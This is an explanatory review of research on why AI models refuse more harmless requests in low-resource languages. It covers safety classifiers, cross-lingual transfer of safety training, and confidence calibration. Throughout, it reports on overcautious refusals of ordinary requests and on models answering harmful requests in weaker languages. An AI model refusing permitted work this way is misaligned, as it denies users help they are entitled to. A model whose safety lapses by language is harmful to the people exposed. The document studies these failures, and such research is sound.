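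An early version of Astroware's HaloGuard classifier learned a cruder shortcut. Astroware had translated only the harmful training examples, so the classifier saw non-Latin scripts almost entirely in harmful text. It then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful.

A classifier like this gives harmful and harmless Chinese nearly the same score, so an operator who raised the threshold to stop the false alarms would also let through much of the real harm. Training on too many harmless translations causes the opposite error, missed harm. When Astroware combined its languages without controlling the balance, translated harmless examples grew to about two-thirds of the training pool, and the classifier caught less harm on English tests.

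### Hateful and harmless sentences in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested how much five open systems depend on wording. They used two public test suites in eleven languages, with sentences that native-speaking experts wrote or checked. Each language had 882 to 973 harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, for example because they quote an insult to condemn it. Each also had 138 to 145 hateful sentences without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The harmless and hateful sentences were not matched in pairs, so the two sets can differ in more than their purpose.

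The systems were a keyword list, a toxicity classifier trained in 14 languages, two sizes of Qwen3Guard and the 7-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard. Qwen3Guard's developers report coverage of 119 languages, and PolyGuard's training covered 17, including all eleven in the test. This table gives results for five of the languages and four of the systems, in per cent, with harmless sentences flagged before the slash and hateful sentences missed after it:

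| Language | Keyword list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard, 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7 / 60.7 | 51.8 / 42.1 | 26.2 / 8.6 | 60.7 / 0.7 |
| French | 21.1 / 73.6 | 41.9 / 54.3 | 30.3 / 12.1 | 63.0 / 5.0 |
| Mandarin | 41.5 / 54.3 | 61.8 / 18.6 | 23.0 / 24.3 | 61.2 / 5.7 |
| Arabic | 4.3 / 100 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 69.0 / 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.0 / 100 | 57.7 / 18.6 | 19.9 / 77.1 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

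The toxicity classifier flagged between 39% and 62% of the harmless sentences, depending on the language. It would score a hateful sentence above a harmless one only 52% to 64% of the time, little better than chance, and it ranked them worst in English. Trigger words are therefore a problem in familiar languages as well as unfamiliar ones.

Languages differ mostly in where the scores fall. The toxicity classifier's typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 for both, it missed 54% of hateful sentences in French and 25% in Portuguese, and it flagged 42% of harmless sentences in French and 58% in Portuguese. This is an example of the threshold problem in an actual safety classifier, although neither language is low-resource.

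The larger Qwen3Guard was much better at ranking the sentences in nine languages, with success rates of 77% to 84%. Its success rate was only 59% in Arabic and 54% in Hindi written in Latin letters, as people often write it online. The false alarm rate alone would make Hindi speakers look like the best-served group, but the model barely distinguished harmless Hindi sentences from hateful ones, flagging 19.9% of the former and 22.9% of the latter.

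PolyGuard had its highest false-alarm rate in Arabic and also missed a relatively large share of hateful content in Arabic. Sabadin and colleagues present Arabic as a case of both failures. The evidence for the extra misses is fairly good, but the evidence for the extra false alarms is weak. PolyGuard's highest and lowest false-alarm rates across the eleven languages differ by 12.3 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6 points if the true rates were equal.

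The same is true of the larger Qwen3Guard. Both classifiers raise many false alarms in every language, and the only clear difference between languages is how much hate the classifiers miss. This gives little support to the idea that classifiers cause extra refusals outside English.

The test also has limits as evidence about chatbots. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are designed to judge requests to a chatbot, but the test used mostly standalone statements. None of the languages is low-resource, so the gaps may be larger in languages that are. The false-alarm rates also depend on how Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", is counted. Sabadin and colleagues treated it as safe. Counting it as a flag would have raised the smaller version's false alarms from 40–50% to 78–85% in ten of the languages. All three researchers have ties to a company that develops the kind of moderation systems they argue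 for, though they didn't test its products.

### Training against the script shortcut

To avoid the script shortcut, Astroware included both harmful and harmless examples in every language. It divided harm into narrow types and matched harmful requests with harmless ones that shared their topic and much of their vocabulary. A request for help with arson, for example, might be paired with a question about how investigators recognise it. Astroware then translated both requests in each pair, so that neither the script nor the alarming words would reveal the label. The dataset has about 1.26 million examples in 46 languages.

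Keeping harmful and harmless examples balanced was difficult in low-resource languages. A translation model sometimes replied with a refusal in the target language, and one Swahili refusal ended up in the data labelled as a harmless request. Astroware also used a language model to check that translations of harmful requests kept their meaning. In an Amharic trial, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that further checks, including manual review, found accurate. Astroware turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Leaving it on would have removed most of the harmful Amharic examples and created the kind of imbalance the pairs were meant to prevent.

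These are the results for the smaller of the two HaloGuard models, which has 0.8 billion parameters. The separation d′ and threshold c are calculated from the two error rates:

| Language group | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 3.5 | −1.0 |
| European | 16.2% | 1.0% | 3.3 | −0.7 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 3.0 | −0.7 |
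| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 2.8 | −0.7 |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 1.1 | −1.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 1.0 | −0.8 |

Astroware doesn't list the languages in each group for this test. Its overall averages match these rows if the test covered the 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts, a public benchmark Astroware also used. In that case, "Indic" means only Hindi and "Southeast Asian" means only Thai. There is no row for African languages, although the training data included seven of them.

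HaloGuard's false-alarm rates for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic-script text are close to its English rate, so non-Latin script alone no longer seems to trigger the classifier. Astroware's discussion makes the gap with English look much larger than it is by using a 4.3% rate from separate English benchmarks. HaloGuard does far worse in Indic and Southeast Asian languages, where it wrongly flags about two-thirds of harmless requests. This is the clearest evidence that a classifier can cause many extra refusals in particular languages.

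HaloGuard's separation between harmful and harmless requests, d′, collapses for the Indic group. A badly set threshold isn't the main cause, because c is about the same as for English. If the scores are roughly normal, even the threshold that best balanced the two errors would flag about 29% of harmless Indic requests and miss about 29% of harmful ones. A larger model hardly helps. The 4-billion-parameter version flags fewer harmless Indic requests (60.7%) but misses more harmful ones (9.3%), and d′ stays at about 1.1.

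Astroware blames a shortage of harmful training examples, which make up 28.7% of its Indic data and 45.4% of its English data. That is hard to reconcile with HaloGuard's good results in European languages (26.7%), Arabic-script languages (27.7%) and Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), where the share is even lower. A shortage of harmful examples should also lead mainly to missed harm rather than false alarms. Poor translations or the underlying model's weak grasp of Indic languages may be the cause, but Astroware did not test either.

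### Languages missing from the training data

HaloGuard did badly in Hindi and Thai even though it had training examples in both. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, report that their classifier did no worse in languages for which it had no safety training examples. They started from XLM-R, a model pre-trained on text in 100 languages, and grouped those languages by how similarly the model represents them. They then trained it to classify safety in 13 languages spread across the groups and tested it on 11 others.

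The larger CREST model's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that were correct, averaged 86.3 in English. In the 11 languages the model was not trained on, the average ranged from 82.6 to 86.3, with 83.9 in Hausa and 86.3 in Javanese. Safety classification therefore seems to transfer almost completely to these languages.

Those averages could conceal false alarms. Three of the six test sets (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and RedTeam-2K) consist of harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100 on them. JBB-Behaviors is more informative because half of its requests are harmless. The larger model scored 78.1 on it in English, 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai. Flagging everything would score 66.7, so the model did little better than that in Thai. Bansal and Mishra don't report false-alarm rates, and the non-English versions of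 all six test sets are machine translations, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from false alarms.

Classifiers can also be too lenient with unfamiliar content. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested existing classifiers on requests based on local rules for AI, which language models wrote directly in 12 languages, with a separate set for Canadian French. Some requests were simple, and others were harder because they were phrased like professional or bureaucratic enquiries. PolyGuard caught 67% of the harmful simple requests and flagged 22% of the harmless ones. On the harder requests, it caught 21% and flagged 2%. OpenAI's moderation model caught at most 1% of harmful requests of either kind, with almost no false alarms.

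Much of this is probably a disagreement about what counts as harmful, since general classifiers weren't trained on these rules. When Zhao and colleagues gave the relevant rule to gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that judges text against a supplied policy, it caught 94% of the simple harmful requests and flagged 27% of the harmless ones. The results are averaged over all the languages, mostly high-resource ones, so they can't show how classifiers handle a language they weren't trained on. They do show that a classifier may well let something unfamiliar through. The expectation that unfamiliar languages lead to false alarms needs evidence for each classifier and language, and most of that evidence so far comes from HaloGuard.

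Training in each language seems to help. Zhao and colleagues' own classifier, BabelGuard-7B, had F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.93 on the harder requests in every language. But its training and test requests came from the same rules and templates, so it would probably do worse on real users' requests.

### Refusals from models without a classifier

The main objection to the classifier explanation is that many of the extra refusals come from systems without a separate classifier. Garg and colleagues tested open models, which normally run without one. Gemma itself generated the refusals of harmless Kannada requests, and Aya generated its own refusals in Somali. A faulty classifier can't have blocked those requests, so there must be at least one other cause.

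Classifiers could still add to refusals in low-resource languages in commercial products, and Anthropic's low refusal rates for its Claude models don't count requests that classifiers blocked. To measure the effect, a developer would need to send the same harmless requests in each language with the classifiers on and off, or record whether each refusal came from the model or a classifier.

In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic said that the model's safety classifiers trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that it deliberately tuned them to be cautious even though this means they catch some harmless requests. The figure includes both correct flags and false alarms, and Anthropic doesn't break it down by language, so it could easily hide a problem in a language that few users write in. If 0.1% of sessions were in Kannada, the classifiers could trigger in every one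 of them and raise the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

A classifier could also affect an open model indirectly, if the developer used it during training to filter examples or score replies. If the classifier wrongly flagged harmless Hindi, the chat model could learn to refuse it. None of the refusal studies examines whether this happens. HaloGuard's failures are also relevant to chat models because HaloGuard is itself a language model, built on Qwen3.5 and fine-tuned to recognise harmful requests. If that fine-tuning can work in English and fail in Hindi, a chat model's safety training might fail in the same way, even if no separate classifier is involved.

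## The case that safety training transfers poorly

A chat model learns to refuse mostly from English examples, so its behaviour in Kannada depends on how much of that training carries over. If the model learned fairly precisely which requests to refuse in English but applies the distinction only roughly in Kannada, the extra refusals are mistakes, even if they sound careful. The best evidence comes from experiments that train chat models in some languages and test them in others.

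### How English training reaches another language

The same parameters process English and Kannada, so adjusting them on English examples also changes the Kannada replies. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, derive a formula for this side effect. Training lowers a number called the loss, which is high when the model is unlikely to give the replies in its training data. The gradient of the loss lists how quickly the loss rises as each parameter increases. A training step on English moves every parameter a little way against the English gradient, and to a first approximation

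change in Kannada loss ≈ −η (g_English · g_Kannada)

Here g_English and g_Kannada are the two gradients, and η is the step size. The dot means multiplying the gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the results.

Suppose a model has two parameters and its English gradient is (3, 1). If its Kannada gradient is (2, −1), the dot product is 6 − 1 = 5, and a training step on English examples also improves the Kannada replies. If the Kannada gradient is (0.2, −1), the dot product is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and the same step makes the Kannada replies slightly worse. Kannada training examples add a term proportional to the dot product of the Kannada gradient with itself, which can't be negative, so a small step on Kannada examples helps in Kannada whatever the English gradient is.

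Gradients tend to agree across languages when the model represents sentences with the same meaning in similar ways. It learns to do this mainly from pre-training text. In three models, Miao and colleagues used the parameters they had linked to refusal to compare the internal difference between harmful and harmless text across languages. This difference pointed in a similar direction in English and in every other language they tested, though the match was generally weaker for languages with less pre-training text, such as Nepali.

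Fine-tuning safety-trained models on new languages can also weaken their safety, even when all the new data is harmless. Upadhayay and Behzadan found this in a 2025 experiment, according to Lemofouet and colleagues.

### Two early studies that disagreed

Shen, Tan and colleagues reported in *The Language Barrier* (January 2024) that safety training mainly helps high-resource languages. They started with Meta's LLaMA2-7B before any safety training and machine-translated a public set of human preferences into five high-resource languages and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). They trained one version of the model on demonstrations in all ten languages, and a second on demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning. They also tested Meta's own chat version, whose training data Meta had not described in detail.

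These are the percentages of on-topic replies to harmful requests that were harmful:

| Training | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Demonstrations | 57.4 | 70.6 |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 |

The untrained model was almost equally harmful in both groups, and the gap opened up during safety training. Demonstrations lowered the harmful share by 20 points in the high-resource languages and by 10 in the others. (The published improvements for high-resource languages are three points larger, apparently because the subtraction started from the low-resource baseline.)

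These percentages exclude off-topic replies, and much of the apparent loss of safety in Meta's chat model is a failure to give any usable reply. The model gave on-topic replies to 90.8% of requests in high-resource languages but only 36.8% in low-resource ones. Across all replies, the harmful share fell from roughly 32% in high-resource languages to 21% in low-resource ones, while the share of recognisable refusals fell from about 58% to 16%.

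Shen and colleagues trace the problem to pre-training, because balanced safety data in all ten languages did not close the gap. But their direct test of this idea is weak. They gave demonstrations to a relative of LLaMA2 that had seen more multilingual text, and its share of harmful responses was 2.4 points lower in both high- and low-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points.

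Five months later, *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) found that training models in English to avoid toxic text carried over well to other languages. Yong and Bach had also worked on the 2023 study of GPT-4 in low-resource languages, so they knew the opposing evidence. The team applied direct preference optimisation to several models, using 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation and a preferred non-toxic one. The models then continued about 1,000 provocative prompts in each of 17 languages, 25 times per prompt. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%.

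They also found out why this works in mGPT. Each neuron in certain layers detects a pattern and, when active, makes particular words more likely. Of the model's 196,608 neurons of this kind, 36 responded to provocative English prompts and made toxic words more likely, often words with the same meaning in several languages. Turning those neurons down cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. English training also made these 36 neurons less active in every language.

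Toxicity fell more in languages that the model represents similarly to English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by how often the model's internal representation of a sentence was closest to that of its English translation. The measure had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity, so it accounts for about half of the variation between languages. Hindi, Korean and Czech improved least.

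The two results conflict less than they appear to. Li and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on the task, and all 17 of their languages are high- or medium-resource. They also say that their correlation supports the earlier finding of limited transfer to languages with little pre-training text. The tasks differ too. A model can become less toxic by avoiding a set of words everywhere, but to refuse harmful requests and answer benign ones, it has to judge each request. Avoiding words may transfer to other languages more easily than making that judgement.

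### Reward models that guess

Reinforcement learning adds another possible point of failure, because a second model, called a reward model, has to score the replies. Researchers test reward models by counting how often they score the better of two replies higher, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) puts their accuracy in low-resource languages at 49–50% and concludes that safety training after pre-training is "structurally ineffective" there.

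Those numbers come from Shen and colleagues, who trained one reward model in two ways on machine-translated preferences. Its accuracy was 49.4% and 49.9% in low-resource languages, and 63.3% and 65.9% in high-resource ones. A reward model that is right less than two-thirds of the time even in its best languages is a poor basis for general conclusions. In high-resource languages, reinforcement learning with it even undid part of the benefit of training on demonstrations.

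Later work supports the direction of the gap more strongly than its size. *M-RewardBench* (2024) tested a range of reward models in 23 languages and found they did significantly worse outside English, and worse still in languages with fewer resources. *mR3* (2025) also says the gap persists. But "low-resource" covers very different cases here too. *Relic* (2025), which tries to improve reward models for Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, treats Kannada as one of nine better-resourced helper languages, so chance-level accuracy in Igbo or Kamba is weak evidence about accuracy in Kannada.

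Reward models can also favour a language as a whole. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compared four reward models and four language models used as judges, and found higher scores for lower-resource languages. Adding the same bonus to every Swahili reply doesn't change which of two Swahili replies scores higher, but it could let bad Swahili replies into a training set if a developer keeps everything above a fixed score.

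This evidence doesn't explain extra refusals very well. A reward model that ranks responses at random in a language will rank a refusal above an answer about half the time, so it should not teach the language model to favour either in that language. Direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model, also transfers unevenly across languages.

### Twelve European languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* reports the RefusEU experiments, which test whether refusals themselves transfer between languages. The researchers started with 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models whose refusal behaviour others had already removed. They used direct preference optimisation to retrain the models on different mixtures of languages, with 2,889 examples per language, then tested them on 1,400 harmful requests in each language.

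This table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully. The higher-resource group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the lower-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training languages | 8B, higher | 8B, lower | 70B, higher | 70B, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
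| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six higher-resource | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The researchers conclude that English-only training is not enough, and the 70B results support this. After English-only training, the 70B model still answered 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training in all twelve languages. But English-only training did remove most of the harmful answers in every language. The balanced twelve-language mixture also had twelve times as many examples as the English one, so some of its advantage may come from the amount of data.

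The 8B results don't follow the same pattern. The paper's text describes the balanced mixture as safest for both model sizes, but its figures show that the 8B model was safer in the lower-resource group after training on English alone. However, after that training, the model often stopped replying in the user's language. The share of replies in the right language dropped by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, so the model had apparently learned to refuse without learning to do so in languages such as Czech.

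Eleven further runs each trained the 8B model on a single non-English language. With equal amounts of data, safety training in English transferred far better than training in the Baltic languages. The model trained on English gave harmful answers to at most 6.2% of harmful requests in any language. The model trained on Latvian did so for 8.1% of requests in Latvian and 35.0% in English. Training also transferred well between related languages, and training on Polish worked nearly as well in Czech as in Polish. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry inside models, where what transfers depends on how well the model was safety-trained in the source language.

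Two features of the design probably make transfer look easier than it is. The Llama models had been through safety training before they stopped refusing, so a few thousand English examples may have restored refusal behaviour that already covered several languages. Also, even Latvian has far more text online than Amharic or Igbo.

Multilingual training reduced the models' general knowledge only slightly. On Global MMLU, a multilingual exam, the 70B model's average score fell from 73.0% to 72.7%, and the 8B model's from 52.4% to 52.0%. These scores don't show whether the models began refusing ordinary requests, which training on pairs that reward only refusal might cause. The researchers also gave the models 50 harmless writing tasks per language, but a judge scored the replies for fluency and use of the correct language, so a well-written refusal could pass.

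### Neurons that several languages share

If English safety training works through parts of a model that languages share, it should be possible to find those parts. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for them in the attention layers, where a model combines information from different words. They measured how much each neuron influenced the model's output on 802 harmful prompts and 1,000 ordinary ones. They defined a language's safety neurons as those that were especially important for the harmful prompts and less important for the ordinary ones. Neurons that were also on the English list counted as shared, and these made up less than 0.3% of all neurons.

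To check that the safety neurons cause refusals, the researchers disabled them. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 67.0% of harmful requests on one benchmark, up from 30.2%, while disabling the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. Disabling only the shared neurons raised the rate in non-English languages from 34.3% to 40.7%. The shared neurons therefore contribute to refusals, but this increase is much smaller than the first, and the researchers overstate it by describing it as a comparable collapse.

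They then froze the rest of the model and trained only the English safety neurons, about 0.5% of the parameters, on the 802 harmful prompts and matching refusals, in English and in translation. These are the rates of harmful answers for Llama-3.1-8B on a second benchmark, MultiJail:

| What the training changed | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.5% |
| Randomly chosen neurons | 13.1% |
| All parameters | 3.8% |
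| English safety neurons | 2.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the training data, since training randomly chosen neurons produced more than half of it. Training the safety neurons instead helped further and preserved general ability. Training all the parameters of Gemma-2-9B reduced its score on the MMLU exam from 79.0% to 12.9%, while training only the safety neurons left it at 79.4%.

The training also transferred to Bengali when the researchers left that language out of the training data, cutting harmful answers in Bengali from around 70% to between 13% and 15%. Training on English examples alone had inconsistent results. It cut Llama's rate of harmful answers from 30.2% to 7.2% on the first benchmark but raised Gemma's from 7.8% to 42.9%. The gradient formula allows for this, since an update on English examples can make a model less safe in another language. Some of the published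 figures look like copying errors (two different models have identical scores for one training method), so the large differences are more reliable than the exact figures.

Miao and colleagues followed this up by tracing connections between safety neurons in successive layers, and got similar results. Their method reduced Llama's harmful answers in Swahili from 48.6% to 1.4% on one benchmark and from 37.8% to 5.7% on the other. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 conclusion that safety training in low-resource languages barely helps. Llama 3.1 is newer than LLaMA2, and may have learned enough Swahili in pre-training for the examples to work.

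After training, refusals on an English test of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3-8B and fell slightly for Llama and Gemma. All three models refused less than 1% of multilingual exam questions, but exam questions rarely resemble dangerous requests, so this result is reassuring only about the mildest cases. We still don't know how the trained models would treat a Swahili question that sounds alarming but is harmless.

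### Why poor transfer might add refusals

All of this explains why models fail to refuse harmful requests. On the simplest view, a model that carries over only part of its English safety training should behave more like a model with none, and so answer more requests, both harmful and harmless. Some models do roughly that. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo-3.1-32B gave harmful answers to none of 200 dangerous requests in English, but to 13.7% of the translated versions. It refused only 4.6% of the harmless counterparts.

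Lucas and colleagues claim that speakers of low-resource languages get both more harmful answers and more false refusals. Their example of a false refusal is a Javanese student whose question about the Indonesian killings of 1965–66 is refused, for which they cite Shen and colleagues. But Shen and colleagues tested malicious requests, and their relevance measure counts off-target replies to those requests, so their study is not evidence about refusals of harmless questions.

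A better argument extends the trigger-word problem from classifiers to chat models. A model's sensitivity to alarming words may transfer to other languages more easily than its ability to tell when those words are harmless. A word such as "kill" has a direct counterpart in most languages, but recognising that a Kannada sentence is about computer programs depends more on how much Kannada the model has read.

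There is decent evidence that models learn such cues. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that safety training ties refusal to the harmless features of harmful examples as well as to the harmful features. *Refuse without Refusal* splits the refusals in training data into a stock statement ("I can't help with that") and an explanation of the problem. The stock statements made models rely more on superficial cues, and training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals. Word-level cues plausibly transfer between languages, since the toxic neurons in mGPT promote words with the same meaning in several languages. The claim that the limiting distinctions transfer less well is still mostly an inference.

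Poor transfer could produce both kinds of error, refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones. Suppose English training teaches a model to add 3 to a request's harmfulness score for an alarming word, subtract 3 for an innocent context, and refuse if the score exceeds 1.5. Suppose also that in another language the model detects each feature at a fraction of its English strength.

| Language | Alarming word | Innocent context | Harmful request | Harmless lookalike |
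|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 100% | 3.0, refused | 0.0, answered |
| Moderate coverage | 80% | 25% | 2.4, refused | 1.65, refused |
| Very little coverage | 40% | 10% | 1.2, answered | 0.9, answered |

If something like this is happening, extra refusals of harmless requests should be most common in languages that a model handles moderately well, and should become rarer in those it can barely handle. The refusal studies provide only weak evidence of this pattern. Refusals of harmless requests rose in all five Indian languages, but most of the models tested in Somali refused few such requests, and they often produced unusable text.

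The Indian results are also hard to explain this way, because few of the everyday instructions in that study probably contain an alarming word. The cue would have to be something more ordinary, such as a phrase that often opens harmful requests in the training data. It could even be the language itself, as in the early version of HaloGuard, if most of a chat model's Kannada safety examples ended in a refusal. The refusals would then come from unbalanced training in Kannada and have little to do with transfer from English.

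### A training study that measured both rates

Neuwinger and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests and also measured how the training affected responses to harmless ones. The training data covered 44 languages and included harmful requests with refusals, similar-looking harmless requests with helpful answers, and general instructions. They first trained each model on these examples, then applied direct preference optimisation to pairs of its own replies.

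The results below are averages over the 60 languages in the larger test. The arrows run from the original chat model to the model after training on demonstrations, and then after training on preferences. d′ and c are calculated from the two rates, with every reply that wasn't harmful counted as a refusal.

| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 2.7 → 2.3 → 2.7 | 0.6 → −0.6 → −0.5 |
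| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 2.7 → 3.2 → 3.7 | 0.3 → −0.5 → −0.2 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 2.5 → 3.0 → 3.7 | 0.0 → −0.4 → −0.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 3.0% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 13.5% → 6.0% | 2.7 → 3.0 → 3.8 | −0.6 → −0.4 → −0.3 |

Olmo initially gave many harmful answers and refused few harmless requests, which is the pattern that poor transfer most naturally predicts. Adding safety demonstrations in many languages made it refuse ten times as many harmless requests, mostly by shifting the threshold (c), even though the data included good answers to harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

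Preference training then improved the separation, d′, in all four models. Three of them gave fewer harmful answers than at the start while reducing or barely increasing their refusals of harmless requests. Making a model safer outside English therefore doesn't have to make it refuse many more harmless requests. Safety also improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those it included, so the training transferred better than the 2024 results would suggest.

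The absolute rates are less certain than the changes, because a language model judged the replies and the human experts disputed many of the "harmless" labels. Averages over dozens of languages also can't show whether refusals of benign requests rose more in Kannada than in English, which is the difference that poor transfer is supposed to explain.

Still, the two kinds of change match those in the Indic study. Qwen3-32B mainly lost separation in Kannada, as one would expect if its English boundary had blurred, so poor transfer is a natural explanation. Gemma-3-27B mainly became more willing to refuse, which looks more like Olmo after the demonstrations. Training on many refusal examples in Indian languages would explain this change at least as well as poor transfer.

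## Whether models know when they are likely to be wrong in low-resource languages

If the model refuses more in Kannada out of principled caution, it must have an internal signal that gets stronger when the model is about to make a mistake in Kannada. Most research on such signals uses exam or trivia questions, because researchers can check which answers are wrong.

### Calibration error and AUROC

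A model's confidence is usually the probability it assigns to its own answer. Two measures of how useful that probability is can give conflicting results.

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap in each group and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it is 90% confident and gets 45 right, which is 75%. On the other 40 it is 60% confident and gets 26 right, which is 65%. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

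AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Suppose a model gives three right answers with confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones with confidences of 70% and 50%. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%.

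A model that was 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time would have a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 50%. Its confidence would be accurate on average but useless for deciding which questions to decline. Halving every confidence in the AUROC example would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC at 83%. Developers can fix bad calibration fairly easily, with some labelled examples and a new threshold. A low AUROC is more serious for caution, because no threshold separates the wrong answers from the right ones well.

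### Unfamiliar questions in English

A model's confidence can mislead on unfamiliar material even within one language. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, a small, early language model, to answer questions from one dataset by picking a phrase from a passage. They then tested it on an equal mix of questions from that dataset and from another, such as one based on news articles or trivia. The model was over-confident on the unfamiliar questions, so it abstained from them too rarely.

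They then trained a separate program to predict the model's errors. It used only the lengths of the passage and the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Its training examples came from the familiar dataset and from a third source that didn't appear in the test. These are the shares of questions each method could answer while keeping 80% of its answers correct, averaged over 20 combinations of datasets:

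| Method | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 48.2% |
| Raw confidence, after also training the model on the third source | 51.8% |
| Error predictor, familiar questions only | 53.7% |
| Error predictor, familiar questions and third source | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% |

Training the error predictor on one kind of unfamiliar question improved it, even though the test used another kind. Similarly, labelled mistakes in Hindi might help a developer predict mistakes in Kannada. However, the result was still well short of 74.9%, and BERT is tiny by current standards.

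### Confidence falls more slowly than accuracy

The best recent evidence across languages comes from *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, published in November 2026. In it, 25 open decision models with 26 to 57 billion parameters answered the same questions in English and 13 other languages. The tasks ranged from school subjects to labelling harmful requests.

The first two columns of figures show the change from English in percentage points. The third shows the accuracy of a model's accepted answers under a confidence threshold that gives 95% accuracy in English. The last shows the share of answers a model can accept if the developer resets the threshold to give 95% accuracy in the language itself. In English that share is about 85%.

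| Language | Accuracy | Confidence | Accuracy at English threshold | Accepted at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% | 61.5% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% | 66.7% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% | 70.8% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% | 79.2% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% | 73.4% |

Confidence falls in the harder languages, but only about half as much as it should. When the confidence threshold set for English is applied to Tamil, the error rate among accepted answers doubles from 5% to 10%. A model that used this threshold to decide when to abstain would therefore abstain too little outside English, whereas the behaviour to be explained is that models refuse more in low-resource languages.

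Models' ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones declines less. Average AUROC falls from 88.9% in English to 86.7% in other languages. For Tamil, the drop is from 89.5% in English to 85.3%. If confidence scores roughly follow a bell curve, a model that declined half of its wrong answers would also lose about 4% of its right ones in English and 7% in Tamil. So these models have a usable signal of their own errors, even where they are weakest. However, the figures pool easy and hard tasks, and ranking answers within a single task may be harder.

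Temperature scaling, the usual way to correct a model's confidence, uses one number to make all of its probabilities more or less extreme without changing which option is most likely. When the researchers chose that number using English questions and reused it in the other languages, the models went from 2.7 points over-confident to 2.1 points under-confident. A developer who did this could make a model abstain too often outside English.

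The models in that average varied a lot. Up to about half of the under-confidence could come from two models, both built on Qwen3.5, whose calibration error rose from 4.8% to 13.6%. In the other 23 models, the English correction reduced the average calibration error from 4.0% to 3.0%. A correction based on 500 questions in each language reduced it to 2.4%.

A model need not be over-confident in its weaker languages. In Jeffan-31B-1710, a model built on Gemma 4, confidence fell almost exactly as much as accuracy outside English. In the original Gemma 4, which had not been trained for these decisions, confidence rose by 0.2 points while accuracy fell by 2.8. Later training evidently affects how well confidence tracks accuracy when the language changes, so a developer who wants principled caution can probably improve this through training.

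### Knowledge questions and reasoning questions

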